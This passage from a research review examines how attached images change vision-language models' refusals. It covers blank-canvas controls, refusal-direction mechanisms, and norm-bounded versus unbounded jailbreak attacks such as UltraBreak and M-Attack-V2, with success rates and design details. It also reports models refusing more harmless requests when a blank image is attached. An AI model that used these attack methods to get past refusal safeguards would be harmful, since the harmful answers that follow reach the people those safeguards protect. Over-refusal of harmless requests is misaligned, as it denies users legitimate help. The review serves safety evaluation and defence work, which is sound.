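Even two judges of the same kind can give different results. Zhang and colleagues report that different judges gave ASRs that differed by a factor of two to four on the same stored answers, mostly because they scored half-finished computer code differently. Neither noise study changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so we can't tell which accounts for most of the conflict. I think that noise made some older VLMs more toxic, and that there is no good evidence yet that it makes current ones more willing to answer harmful requests.

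### The blank-image control

The studies of style and noise compared one attached image with another, so they did not confuse the effect of changing the image with the effect of attaching one. The blank-canvas test by Zhang and colleagues shows how much attaching an image can matter. Every request in a given test came with the same white image, so the image could not contain information about the request.

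The table shows refusals of harmless requests that sound sensitive, and ASR on harmful ones. Each cell covers 100 requests.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, no image → canvas | Harmful ASR, no image → canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |
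| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53% → 82% | 2% → 1% |
| Pixtral 12B | 4% → 2% | 48% → 81% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10% → 2% | 37% → 76% |

On three of the four commercial models, the canvas made answers more cautious on both kinds of request. Claude's drop in ASR is well established, but the drops for the other two rest on five or six requests each. On two open models, Pixtral 12B and LLaVA-1.5, the canvas instead roughly doubled ASR or came close to it.

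Refusals rose mainly for borderline requests. For plainly neutral instructions, the canvas changed the refusal rate by at most two percentage points on three of the four commercial models. The first sample of borderline requests covered only deception and harassment, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on three models with 300 requests spread over ten topics. In the repeat, the canvas raised the refusal rate by 52 points for Claude and 36 for GPT-4o mini, both close to the first results, and by 35 for Flash-Lite, up from 23.

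They also checked whether models refused more simply because the input was longer, since an image adds hundreds or thousands of tokens. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they padded the text with filler until it used about as many tokens as a large canvas. The model refused 54% of the harmless requests with or without the filler, and 86% with the canvas. On the three affected commercial models, a system message saying to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 percentage points of the increase in refusals.

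The canvas barely affected Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the wording of the system message did. With no image attached, the model refused 14% of the borderline requests. A system message instructing it to respond to the text raised this to 24%, and adding an instruction to disregard any attached file raised it to 40%. Explaining a texture to the model in the prompt may therefore change its refusal rate even if the texture itself has no effect.

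#### Colour, size and drawing

A blank canvas is not a perfectly neutral image, because its colour or size affects refusals on some models. On Flash-Lite, the refusal rate was 22 points higher with a black canvas than with a white one of the same size. On GPT-4o mini, the two colours produced nearly the same rate. On Qwen3-VL-8B, colour had only a small effect, but size had a larger one. Compared with no image, a white canvas raised refusals by 23 points at 256 by 256 pixels, 26 points at 512 by 512, 31 points at 1,024 by 1,024, and 36 points at 1,536 by 1,536.

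Replacing a blank image with a line drawing changed refusals again. Zhang and colleagues compared a blank square with three line drawings of the same size, none related to the requests.

| Model | Blank canvas | Three line drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 67–74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 34% | 54–63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46% | 37–39% |

These results are the closest the study comes to testing visual patterns. Compared with a blank image, an irrelevant drawing made two models more cautious and one slightly less cautious. But line drawings are not textures, and these requests were harmless. The study did not measure how colour, size or drawings affect ASR on harmful requests, and it did not include natural photographs or images designed as attacks.

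If ASO's editor shrank some images from 1,024 to 512 pixels a side, that alone might reduce refusals on Qwen3-VL. The difference between those sizes was five points for the blank canvas, and ASO's whole gain with QR Attack was four. This is only a possibility, because the ASO paper does not give the original sizes and a blank canvas may affect the model differently from a picture with content.

#### What goes wrong without the control

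On Pixtral 12B, harmful requests have an attack success rate (ASR) of 48% as plain text and about 81% with a blank white image attached. A texture that had no more effect than the blank image would therefore appear to raise ASR by about 33 points if it were compared only with plain text.

On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error could go the other way. ASR was 18% for text alone and zero with a blank canvas. A texture with an ASR of 9% would therefore raise the rate by nine percentage points over the blank canvas, but it would seem to make the model safer if compared with text alone.

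The effect of an image also depends on how the attacker words the request. Qwen3-VL-8B answered so few plain harmful requests from the original set that the canvas could hardly reduce the number further. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried 100 other harmful requests, first in plain language and then in three published disguises. The canvas lowered ASR from 17% to 7% for plain requests. With two mathematical disguises, ASR fell from 52% to 40% and from 51% to 46%. With requests disguised as computer code, it rose from 63% to 73%, though this rise was just short of significance at the usual threshold. A control run with plain requests therefore can't replace one with disguised requests.

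The most useful control for a texture is a blank image of the same size and similar average colour, sent with the same text. A copy of the texture with its pixels shuffled would also help. It would keep the colours and brightness levels but lose the pattern, so any difference in refusals between the texture and the shuffled copy would have to come from the pattern.

### Procedural textures

None of these experiments tested a procedural texture. ASO's charcoal and pencil styles come from a trained image editor with a huge number of parameters and can't be reduced to a short formula with four settings. Gaussian noise comes from a formula, but it lacks the bands, cells or other structure of a texture in the usual sense. The Perlin and Worley patterns that Co, Yan and their colleagues studied changed the labels given by image classifiers, which don't refuse requests. The textured attack on VLMs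 by Fang and colleagues also leaves the question open, because it aimed to make models apologise rather than comply.

Perlin noise may not affect refusals the way a charcoal drawing does. A charcoal drawing replaces the whole look of a picture and may change its colours, edges and small text together. A Perlin pattern laid over a photograph leaves the original partly visible, and on an empty canvas it depicts nothing. Depending on the model, Perlin noise could reduce refusals, increase them as the line drawings did on Claude, or have no more effect than a blank image.

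The basic experiment would require fairly few resources. A researcher could pair harmful requests stated fully in the text with patterns generated from a published range of settings, then send the same requests with matched blank and shuffled images. Choosing the settings on one half of the requests and reporting ASR on the other half would avoid the selection problem in ASO. Giving every condition the same number of tries would help keep chance successes from being counted as an effect of the pattern.

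## Why might an image's appearance change a refusal?

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why adding or changing an image could make a model stop refusing.

- Misreading: the model doesn't recognise the harmful content, so it sees nothing to refuse.
- A training gap: the model recognises the content, but its safety training doesn't extend to images that look like this one.
- An internal shift: attaching any image changes the signal inside the model that governs refusal.

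Each explanation makes different predictions about harmless questions and blank images.

| Explanation | Harmless questions about the image | Blank or irrelevant image |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Errors rise along with compliance | No effect on a typed request |
| Training gap | Accuracy holds while refusals fall | Little effect, unless blank images are also unfamiliar |
| Internal shift | Accuracy may hold | Refusals change here too |

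These explanations can overlap. A gap in training must have some effect inside the network, and that effect could be a shift in the refusal signal. A model can also misread an image in two ways. It may not recognize what the picture shows, in which case it can rarely give useful help with it, or it may recognize the object but not that the request is dangerous.

### Separating misreading from compliance

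Many studies count every reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. If a charcoal filter makes a picture unreadable and the model replies with a paragraph about something else, the measured attack success rate (ASR) goes up, although the model gave no harmful help. The ASR alone therefore doesn't show whether the model misread the image or has a gap in its safety training.

Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Seeing the Threat*, score replies in two stages to avoid this. The first stage sorts each reply into one of three classes, whose shares add up to 1:

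refusal + failure to follow the request + harmful compliance = 1

The second stage rates how specific and useful a harmful reply is, from 1 to 5, and rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. It also classifies refusals as hard (no information), soft (only general background) or partial (some of what the user asked for). An OpenAI model judged each reply three times, and the majority verdict counted. The paper calls the judge GPT-4o-mini in one place and GPT-4.1-mini in another.

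Ren and colleagues tested four open VLMs on four sets of requests. The first set used images perturbed with gradients, and the second, FigStep, drew the harmful request as text in a picture. The third split the request between text and picture, and the fourth paired text and pictures that are harmless separately but harmful together. The table gives the total for the three kinds of refusal. Its last column shows the attack success rate (ASR) under the older method, which counts every response except a refusal as a success.

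| Model | Refused | Did not follow | Complied | "ASR" by the older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 2.5 | 42% | 1% | 57% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 39% | 1% | 59% | 61% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36% | 15% | 48% | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 20% | 76% | 4% | 80% |

Llama looks like the least safe of the four by the older method, yet it complied far less often than the others.

If the model misreads a restyled image, this scoring should mainly show a larger share of replies that don't follow the request. If the cause is a training gap, harmful compliance should rise while the share of replies that don't follow the request stays about the same. Ren and colleagues didn't make this comparison because they didn't vary the style of their images. This scoring also can't identify cases where the model recognizes the object but misses the danger, because the result is ordinary compliance.

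The non-following class probably includes many mistaken refusals as well as misreadings. Llama often declined unrelated requests because it treated them as attempts to identify a person, and the judge's instructions give non-following priority when a reply fits several classes. The overall severity ratings are unusable because InternVL's is 1.43 on a scale that stops at 1, and Llama's is 0.14 although its ratings on the four sets run from 0.49 to 0.70.

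Ren and colleagues also looked inside the models to ask why FigStep works. For each image patch, they took the vector that the projection passes to the language model and found the word w whose own vector, E_w, points in the most similar direction:

nearest word = the w that maximises cos(W · f(x), E_w)

Here f(x) is the vision encoder's output for the patch and W is the projection. LLaVA gave a 24-by-24 grid of words. LLaVA couldn't read the text in the picture correctly, but the grid contained relevant words such as "illegal", "organ" and "method". Llama refused to read the text. Llama's vocabulary was too large to inspect directly, so a second language model summarised the nearest words, and the summary was related to the picture.

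This suggests that a model can take in the meaning of a picture without being able to transcribe it. LLaVA's results are consistent with that, since it complied with 48% of the FigStep requests and failed to follow only 2%. But the word grids come from a few examples, and a nearby word vector doesn't prove that the language model uses that word. Ren and colleagues didn't test whether it does by changing anything inside the models. Qwen read the text correctly and complied with 60% of the FigStep requests, more than any other model, which contradicts their suggestion that accurate text reading makes a model more resistant.

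### Do models understand the requests they fail to refuse?

In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report more direct evidence against simple misreading. They took 972 samples from MM-SafetyBench, each with a text-only version and a version that moves part of the meaning into a picture. When the picture was used, refusal rates for harmful requests fell by an average of about 32 percentage points across four open models, by 26 points for GPT-5.4-mini, and by 22 points for Gemini 3 Flash.

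The researchers then checked whether the pictures had made the requests harder to understand. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash judged that 97% and 98% of the harmful pairs had the same intent in both versions. When a model failed to refuse a picture request, 83% to 98% of its replies addressed the harmful intent at least partly, depending on the model, and only 1% to 16% were off-topic. The models mostly identified what the user wanted, although a model can address a dangerous topic without having detected the danger.

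Misreading an image can protect a model. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) hid harmful concepts in analogy puzzles that the model had to solve before answering. They scored misunderstandings separately from refusals. Models misunderstood picture puzzles more often than text ones and complied less often. The attack success rate was 14% with pictures and 40% with text for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 13% and 25% for GPT-5.2. If misreading caused compliance, models should have complied more often with the picture puzzles. Azulay and colleagues expect such attacks to become more effective as models get better at interpreting images.

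Azulay and colleagues also replaced a harmful object in a picture with a harmless one and examined Qwen3-VL-8B's internal layers. Words for the original object remained prominent in the middle layers, but the refusal signal in later layers was much weaker than for the original picture. The model seems to have inferred the dangerous meaning from the scene without refusing. The researchers call this result preliminary.

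These experiments show that models can understand a request and still fail to refuse it, as a training gap predicts. But they changed where the meaning was, not the style of the picture. *Adversarial Style Optimization* changed the style but reported no comprehension scores, so a training gap is plausible but untested for charcoal drawings and other textures.

### Refusal directions

To test for an internal shift, researchers need a way to measure the refusal signal. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The standard method, which these studies credit to Arditi and colleagues (2024), compares the activations at the last token of the prompt:

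d = (average for refused requests) − (average for answered requests)

This difference is the refusal direction, d. Adding a multiple of d to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse, and subtracting it makes the model more likely to answer. Researchers can therefore test whether the direction causes refusals, as well as whether it correlates with them.

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, used a related direction that runs from harmful to harmless text requests. They paired each request with either an image or a caption of that image, then trained simple classifiers on the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. The classifiers were right about 90% of the time with captions but only about 65% with images. A classifier trained on captions and tested on images labelled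 about 70% of the harmful inputs "safe".

Zou and colleagues use the term "safety perception distortion" for the way an image moves a model's activations towards the region that harmless text normally occupies. This shift aligned more closely with the "safe" direction for requests the model did not refuse (a cosine similarity above 0.7) than for those it refused (below 0.2). Blank images also moved activations that way, as we would expect if an internal shift explains the change in refusals.

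Their correction, ShiftDC, removes only the part of the movement that lies along the safe direction. If m is the change in activations from caption to image and s is the safe direction, the corrected activations are

x′ = x − (m · s / ‖s‖²) s

Across five open models, the attack success rate (ASR) on pictures that combined a scene with text fell from 58–76% to 35–46%. This supports the claim that the shift contributes to refusal failures. The same tests provide less evidence that pictures alone weaken refusal. For generated scenes without text, ASR was lower than for text-only requests on three models and at most 2.6 percentage points higher on the other two. The study counted any reply without refusal keywords as a success, so its starting rates may include off-topic replies.

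### Does the model miss the danger or fail to act on it?

In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) dispute that images stop a model from recognising danger. They argue that earlier studies removed the harmful words from the text, so the new wording or an ambiguous picture could explain the results. They kept the full harmful request in the text, which is also the better setting for testing a texture.

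In LLaVA-1.5-7B and two other open models, simple classifiers separated three groups almost perfectly: harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. If the models had failed to detect the harm in the requests they answered, those requests should have overlapped with the harmless ones. Many harmful answers also contained warnings about danger or illegality. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models recognised the harm but failed to refuse. The classifiers may have relied partly on other differences between the harmless and harmful requests, such as topic, but the warnings are harder to explain if the models did not detect the harm.

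They then computed a direction in the model's activations from refused harmful requests to answered ones, and measured how far each image moved the activations along it. Removing this movement cut LLaVA's ASR on one set from 84.9% to 12.4%, while its score on a general test of visual ability fell only from 32.1 to 31.6. Adding movement along the direction made the model answer 68% to 80% of the harmful requests it had originally refused. This is strong evidence that the direction affects refusal in LLaVA.

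The size of the shift depended on the picture. When Wei and colleagues covered harmful pictures with increasing amounts of noise, up to pure noise, both the shift and ASR fell. They also ranked five pictures for each request by how well they matched it, and closer matches produced larger shifts and higher ASR. A texture that hides a relevant picture might therefore reduce the shift, while a texture attached to an openly harmful request might still cause some of it.

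### Newer models can shift the other way

Images don't push every model towards compliance. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) found that both safe and unsafe images pointed towards refusal in Gemma 3 4B, a newer open model. They estimated the part of the activations common to all images by averaging the activations for randomly coloured blank images. After they subtracted this average, unsafe images lay closer to refused text and safe images closer to answered text.

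The MARS method strengthens the refusal signal only when the corrected activations already point towards refusal. The table shows how often five models refused to describe images with and without MARS.

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% |
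| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% |

Without the blank-image correction, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images. The intervention also lowered Qwen3.5's score on a test of university-level questions from 50.8% to 38.2%.

These results seem to contradict those of Zou and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things. Zou and colleagues compared each image with its caption, while D'Incà and colleagues first measured where image activations lay without a text baseline. The models probably differ as well. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, a blank canvas made LLaVA-1.5 answer more harmful requests and made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse more harmless ones. An internal shift can explain both effects if its direction depends on the model.

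Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, provide further evidence that an image doesn't always weaken refusal. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On most of the models, the plain requests rarely succeeded, with or without an unrelated harmless image, while images built as attacks succeeded much more often.

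An attack may work better when its picture relates to the request. On Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping generated scenes between requests, so they no longer matched, lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by about 12 percentage points while the text, layout and measured image density stayed the same. Judges disagreed by about 10 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. On Gemma 3 4B, two versions of an attack image that differed in padding and borders had ASRs 19 points apart. That comparison used only one reply per request, but it suggests that meaningless details of appearance can matter too.

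### What the interventions leave open

In *MMAligner*, pushing image activations across a refusal boundary learned from text made models refuse even harmless requests. Training four open models to move harmful image inputs across this boundary then raised the average refusal rate to 99% with less than a 2% loss in general ability. These results show that the refusal mechanism was still present and usable. They don't identify what weakened refusal, because strengthening the mechanism would increase refusals whether the original cause was misreading, a training gap or an internal shift.

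A better test for textures would remove only the change in activations that the texture adds relative to a matched blank image, then compare this with removing a random change of the same size. It would also need harmless comprehension questions about the same images and three-way scoring of replies, because a texture could increase refusals by hiding the picture. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) treats refusals of unanswerable visual questions as distinct from safety refusals, with their own activation direction.

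Current evidence suggests that a model's failure to perceive the image is a poor explanation for harmful compliance. In small open models, an internal shift has the best causal support, although the direction of the shift varies. A training gap fits the comprehension results and could cause the shift, but no experiment has shown that it does so for textures or styles.

We also don't know whether the same mechanism operates in the strongest closed models. Outside researchers can see that GPT-5.4-mini refuses less often when part of a request is in a picture, but they can't measure its activations or remove a shift in them. The largest model in these intervention studies had 34 billion parameters. Models that reason at length before answering may also behave differently, since *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that written reasoning disrupts simple steering along a refusal direction.

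## Do norm-bounded tests miss these refusal failures?

A norm-bounded test can miss a weakness because the bound excludes it or because the attack did not search well enough inside the bound. The evidence for poor search is much stronger. Good evidence also shows that model rankings change with the attack used. No experiment has yet shown that a VLM refuses a request when it is paired with any image inside a norm ball but answers the same request when it is paired with a texture outside the ball.

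### Three meanings of "miss"

| What the test missed | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A failure that exists only outside the norm ball | An image outside the ball that reliably draws a harmful answer, and proof (or at least a very strong search) that no image inside does |
| A failure inside the ball that the search did not find | One image inside the ball that reliably draws a harmful answer |
| A difference between models | Results from both tests on several models, with gaps too large to be chance |

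Showing that a failure exists only outside the norm ball is hardest, because it requires ruling out every image inside the ball. A PGD run that finds no failure doesn't do this. A mathematical proof would, but such proofs exist only for far smaller models. Outsiders can't even run PGD on a closed model.

Whether norm-bounded tests miss these failures also depends on the reference image. A strong Perlin pattern lies far outside the norm ball around a photograph of a street, but a test that uses the pattern itself as the reference image would include it. An attack on refusal doesn't need to start from any particular image, so a tester could cover a wider range of images by using textures as reference images, without raising the perturbation budget.

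Showing that a search missed an attack inside the ball is much easier. One image is enough, and anyone can check its distance from the reference image. The attack should succeed repeatedly, since a single harmful answer may be luck.

A norm-bounded test could underestimate every model's attack success rate (ASR) by half and still help a company choose the safest one, as long as it ranks the models correctly. If a texture test would reverse the ranking, relying on the bounded test could lead the company to deploy the less safe model.

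### Removing the bound on an older model

*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) tested the same kind of attack with several bounds and with none. The bounded attacks used PGD to alter a photograph of a panda to make MiniGPT-4 more likely to write 66 derogatory sentences. The unbounded attack started from random noise and could use any pixel values. The researchers then attached each resulting image to 40 other harmful instructions, sampled ten answers to each and judged the answers by hand.

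They also attached the images to 1,225 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and counted answers that Perspective API rated as toxic.

| Image | Harmful answers to the 40 instructions | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered panda | 40% | 34.8% |
| Budget of 16/255 | 67% | 53.6% |
| Budget of 32/255 | 78% | 59.4% |
| Budget of 64/255 | 79% | 67.2% |
| No bound | 82% | 66.0% |

The middle column combines four categories of instruction that Qi and colleagues reported separately, weighted by the number of instructions that their percentages imply.

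The smallest budget produced about 60% of the unbounded attack's increase. The largest, a quarter of the full pixel range, worked about as well as no bound. It scored slightly higher on toxicity than the unbounded attack, which could have used the same image, so the unbounded search did not find the most toxic image available. This isn't surprising, since the search was optimising for the 66 sentences and not for toxicity in general.

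For MiniGPT-4, a norm-bounded test found most of the refusal failures that an unbounded test found. This result is mainly of historical interest because the model dates from 2023 and gave harmful answers 40% of the time when shown an ordinary image of a panda. The attack also had full access to the model's weights. Qi and colleagues did not test the common budget of 8/255, and their unbounded images were optimised noise, so the comparison does not cover structured textures.

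### Bounded changes to pictures of text

Bounded attacks have also weakened refusals on closed models, at least when the request is in the image. In *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), Cisco researchers rendered harmful prompts as images of text. They measured the distance between each image and its source text in an embedding model, which gives similar vectors to matching images and texts. On all four VLMs they tested, images closer to their text had a higher attack success rate.

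Making the text harder to read, by contrast, weakened the attack. With heavy blur, or a mixture of blur, noise and low contrast, its success rate fell to about 3% on GPT-4o and 0.7% on Claude, even though these changes go far beyond the usual norm bounds.

The follow-up study, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (2026), tried to reverse this with a bounded attack. The attack started from degraded images of text and changed their pixels to bring each image closer to its source text in four embedding models. It didn't require access to the target VLM. Cisco reports a 12.5% limit on the changes, which is about 32/255 if the percentage refers to the pixel range.

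The researchers chose 50 prompts that both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had answered when given as plain text but not when given as degraded images. They sorted the failures into refusals, failures to read the image, and others. The table gives Cisco's reported counts, out of 50, for four of the tests.

| Model and image | Harmful answers | Unreadable or empty | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, very small type | 0 → 1 | 35 → 10 | 10 → 28 |
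| GPT-4o, rotated text | 0 → 8 | 12 → 7 | 28 → not reported |
| Claude, rotated text | 0 → 11 | 13 → 8 | 27 → 19 |
| Claude, heavy blur | 0 → 14 | 39 → 14 | Not reported |

When the type was very small, the attack made the text readable to GPT-4o, which then refused most of the requests. The gain on blurred images with Claude also came largely from readability. The attack made requests readable that Claude hadn't been able to read before, and Claude sometimes answered them.

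Claude's results on rotated text are the best evidence that the attack turned refusals into compliance. Refusals fell by eight. Unreadable images fell by five, which can't explain all 11 harmful answers unless other images became unreadable at the same time. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o on rotated text, where unreadable images fell by five and harmful answers rose by eight, so refusals and miscellaneous failures together fell by only three.

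The researchers' prompt selection makes the attack look somewhat more effective than it was. They kept only prompts that had failed as degraded images, so the success rate could not fall below its starting point of zero. Some of those prompts might also have succeeded if the researchers had sent the same image again. If each had a 5% chance, a second attempt would produce two or three harmful answers out of 50. That is too few to explain Claude's 11 or 14, but it is a substantial share of GPT-4o's eight.

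These images started far from any natural photograph, and the attack made only bounded changes to them. A test that ran PGD on ordinary photographs at the same budget would not have included them. What a bounded test finds can therefore depend on the reference images it starts from.

### Stronger searches at the same budget

A model can look almost immune to norm-bounded attacks until someone improves the search method. The clearest recent example is *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which targets perception rather than refusal by making closed models describe one picture as if it were another.

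M-Attack-V2 improves on an earlier attack, M-Attack. Both use several public encoders to compare random crops of the photograph with the target picture, and change the photograph to make the crops more similar to the target. The gradients from two overlapping crops had almost nothing in common. The encoders cut an image into fixed patches, so even a tiny shift changes what each patch contains.

M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from several crops before each step. If the error in one crop's gradient has variance σ², and the errors in different crops have an average correlation of ρ, the average over K crops has a variance of at most

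σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

If the crops are uncorrelated, averaging ten of them reduces the variance to a tenth. The attack also aims at a few extra pictures that resemble the target, so it depends less on the details of one picture.

The table compares success rates on 100 pairs of images. All the attacks had an L-infinity budget of 16/255.

| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
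|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, best of three versions | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| SSA-CWA | 11% | 12% | 17% |
| AnyAttack | 28% | 19% | 31% |
| M-Attack | 40% | 40% | 85% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 60% | 61% | 97% |
| M-Attack-V2 with two more surrogate models | 73% | 75% | 99% |

Testing Claude Sonnet 5.5 only with AttackVLM, a method from 2023, would have made the model look robust at this budget. AttackVLM found almost no successful perturbations, even though nearly every image in the test had one within the bound.

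The smaller figures are less precise than they look. For what seems to be the same version of M-Attack-V2, the paper's tables give 60%, 68% and 69% on GPT-6 Astra, and 58%, 72% and 76% on GPT-6 Luna. But this variation is far too small to explain the gap between 2% and 97%. Success also depends on the budget. At 8/255, M-Attack-V2 still misled the three tested GPT-6 models 44% to 51% of the time, but at 4/255 no attack exceeded 20%.

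These results show that a low success rate may reflect the attack more than the model. Cisco adapted SSA-CWA, one of the weaker methods in this comparison, so a better search might get the models to comply with more of the requests they refused. Nobody has reported trying this, and the results don't show that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Sonnet 5.5 would answer a harmful request.

### Image attacks that do not transfer

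Outsiders who test refusal on a closed model usually have to build the adversarial image on an open one. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found that such images rarely transfer to other models. Using more than 40 open VLMs, they optimised each image to make a model give harmful answers to many different requests.

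The attack always worked on the model whose gradients it used, usually within 500 steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. When the researchers optimised one image against eight models at once, it worked on all eight. In both cases, the images had little or no effect on other models, including some that shared an encoder or language model with an attacked model.

Attacks transferred better only between models that were almost copies of each other. Schaeffer and colleagues took four VLMs that started from identical weights and differed only in some of their training data. An image built on one raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was built on. Training the same model longer also weakened the attack. After three passes through the training data, the model's score under attack was about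 40%, close to its usual 30%.

Qi and colleagues had earlier reported some transfer, but they measured toxic text. Images built on two other models raised LLaVA's share of toxic answers from 9.2% to 17.9% and 20.6%. Each figure is the highest from four attack versions, and both are well below the 52.3% that an attack on LLaVA itself achieved.

A closed model can therefore withstand a transferred image attack even if it would fail badly against an attacker who had its weights. It might also fail a different black-box test, such as Cisco's images of text. But a norm bound can't be the main reason transfer failed here, because Schaeffer and colleagues describe none. Their images started as noise or a photograph and could change freely over 50,000 steps.

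They suggest that the attacker may have had too much freedom. A 512 by 512 pixel image has 256^(512×512×3) possible versions, a number with almost two million digits. Many of these might exploit quirks of one model, and the search does not favor those that would also work on another. If so, restricting the attacker to simpler patterns might help attacks transfer between models. Allowing only a texture with a few settings is a very strong restriction, though, and may exclude every image that works.

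### UltraBreak

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, restricted the image without using a norm ball. Their attack, UltraBreak, places an optimised patch on a blank image. During the search, the program randomly moves, rotates and resizes the patch, which favours patterns that survive such changes. It also penalises total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ:

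TV(x) = Σ √[(x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))² + (x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))²]

The total variation penalty discourages rough patterns, however close they are to a reference image. Solid black and solid white both have a total variation of zero, even though they are as far apart in pixel distance as two images can be. The search also rewards answers close in meaning to a harmful target, instead of requiring exact words.

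Cui and colleagues optimised a single image on Qwen2-VL-7B and used it with every request. The image is a smooth pattern with letter-like shapes, so it is a texture only in a loose sense. On five other open models, it raised the average attack success rate from 41% to 71% on one set of requests and from 6% to 52% on another.

UltraBreak also rewords the request to encourage a direct answer, so these gains don't come from the image alone. Cui and colleagues tested the new wording both without an image and with an image optimised without the constraints. The table gives ASR on 315 requests not used in the search.

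| Model | New wording, no image | With unconstrained image | With UltraBreak image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 51% | 49% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12% | 27% | 60% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 92% | 84% | 88% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 8% | 48% | 66% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the new wording accounted for the entire increase in ASR, and the image slightly reduced it. On Qwen2.5-VL, the constraints made a large difference, which is good evidence that simpler patterns can transfer better. The GLM-4.1V result is harder to interpret because even the unconstrained image, which Cui and colleagues describe as overfitted to the surrogate model, raised ASR by 40 points. Attaching any image might have had much of this effect, as a blank canvas did on LLaVA-1.5 and Pixtral, but the study has no blank-image control.

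The results on closed models are weaker. The attack success rate rose from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. Judging by the percentages, each model was tested on about 50 requests, so each of these gains amounts to only five to seven requests. The rate rose from 24% to 26% on GPT-5, or about one request, and fell from 30% to 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two other attack images also lowered Sonnet 4.5's rate, which fits the finding that even a blank image can make some Claude models more cautious.

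The HarmBench classifier, which Cui and colleagues used to decide which answers were harmful, may also be unreliable. Schaeffer and colleagues tried it but left out its results because it often disagreed with their own judgements. A second measure does support the gains on open models. UltraBreak's answers also scored higher on StrongREJECT, which rates how specific and convincing a harmful answer is.

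UltraBreak shows that an image without a norm bound can transfer between some open models where earlier attacks mostly failed. This doesn't establish that the bound was the obstacle, because Cui and colleagues did not repeat their search inside a norm ball. The same constraints and scoring of answers might also have improved transfer there.

### Attacks can rank models differently

The same study gives direct evidence that the choice of attack can change which model looks safest. The table compares three attacks on the same 315 requests: UltraBreak, FigStep (which uses pictures of text), and VAJM (by Qi and colleagues).

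| Model | No attack | VAJM | FigStep | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 23% | 12% | 70% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14% | 29% | 54% | 60% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 80% | 57% | 48% | 88% |
| Kimi-VL | 39% | 41% | 73% | 68% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 46% | 68% | 88% | 66% |

LLaVA-1.6 looks safest of the five models under FigStep and least safe under UltraBreak. Qwen-VL-Chat has the lowest ASR under VAJM but the second-highest under UltraBreak. With 315 requests, a gap of five percentage points could be due to chance, but these reversals are much larger.

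The attacks' results could differ for several reasons. FigStep needs a new image for each request, while the other two attacks use one image for all requests. UltraBreak rewords the request. VAJM's image was optimised to produce derogatory sentences, and it failed even on Qwen2-VL-7B, where its ASR was 1%, compared with 18% with no attack and 98% for another attack with access to the weights.

A single attack is therefore a poor basis for comparing models' safety. It is still unknown whether a bounded attack and a texture would give conflicting results in this way, because none of these comparisons changed only the kind of image.

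### A matched test

To find out whether textures reveal refusal failures that a bounded attack misses, a tester needs to send the same requests to the same models under six conditions.

| Condition | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| No image | How often the model answers the request alone |
| Blank image | The effect of attaching any image |
| Random noise | The effect of an unstructured disturbance |
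| Bounded attack | What the usual kind of test finds |
| Unselected texture | The effect of a texture whose settings nobody has optimised |
| Optimised texture | The added effect of searching for good settings |

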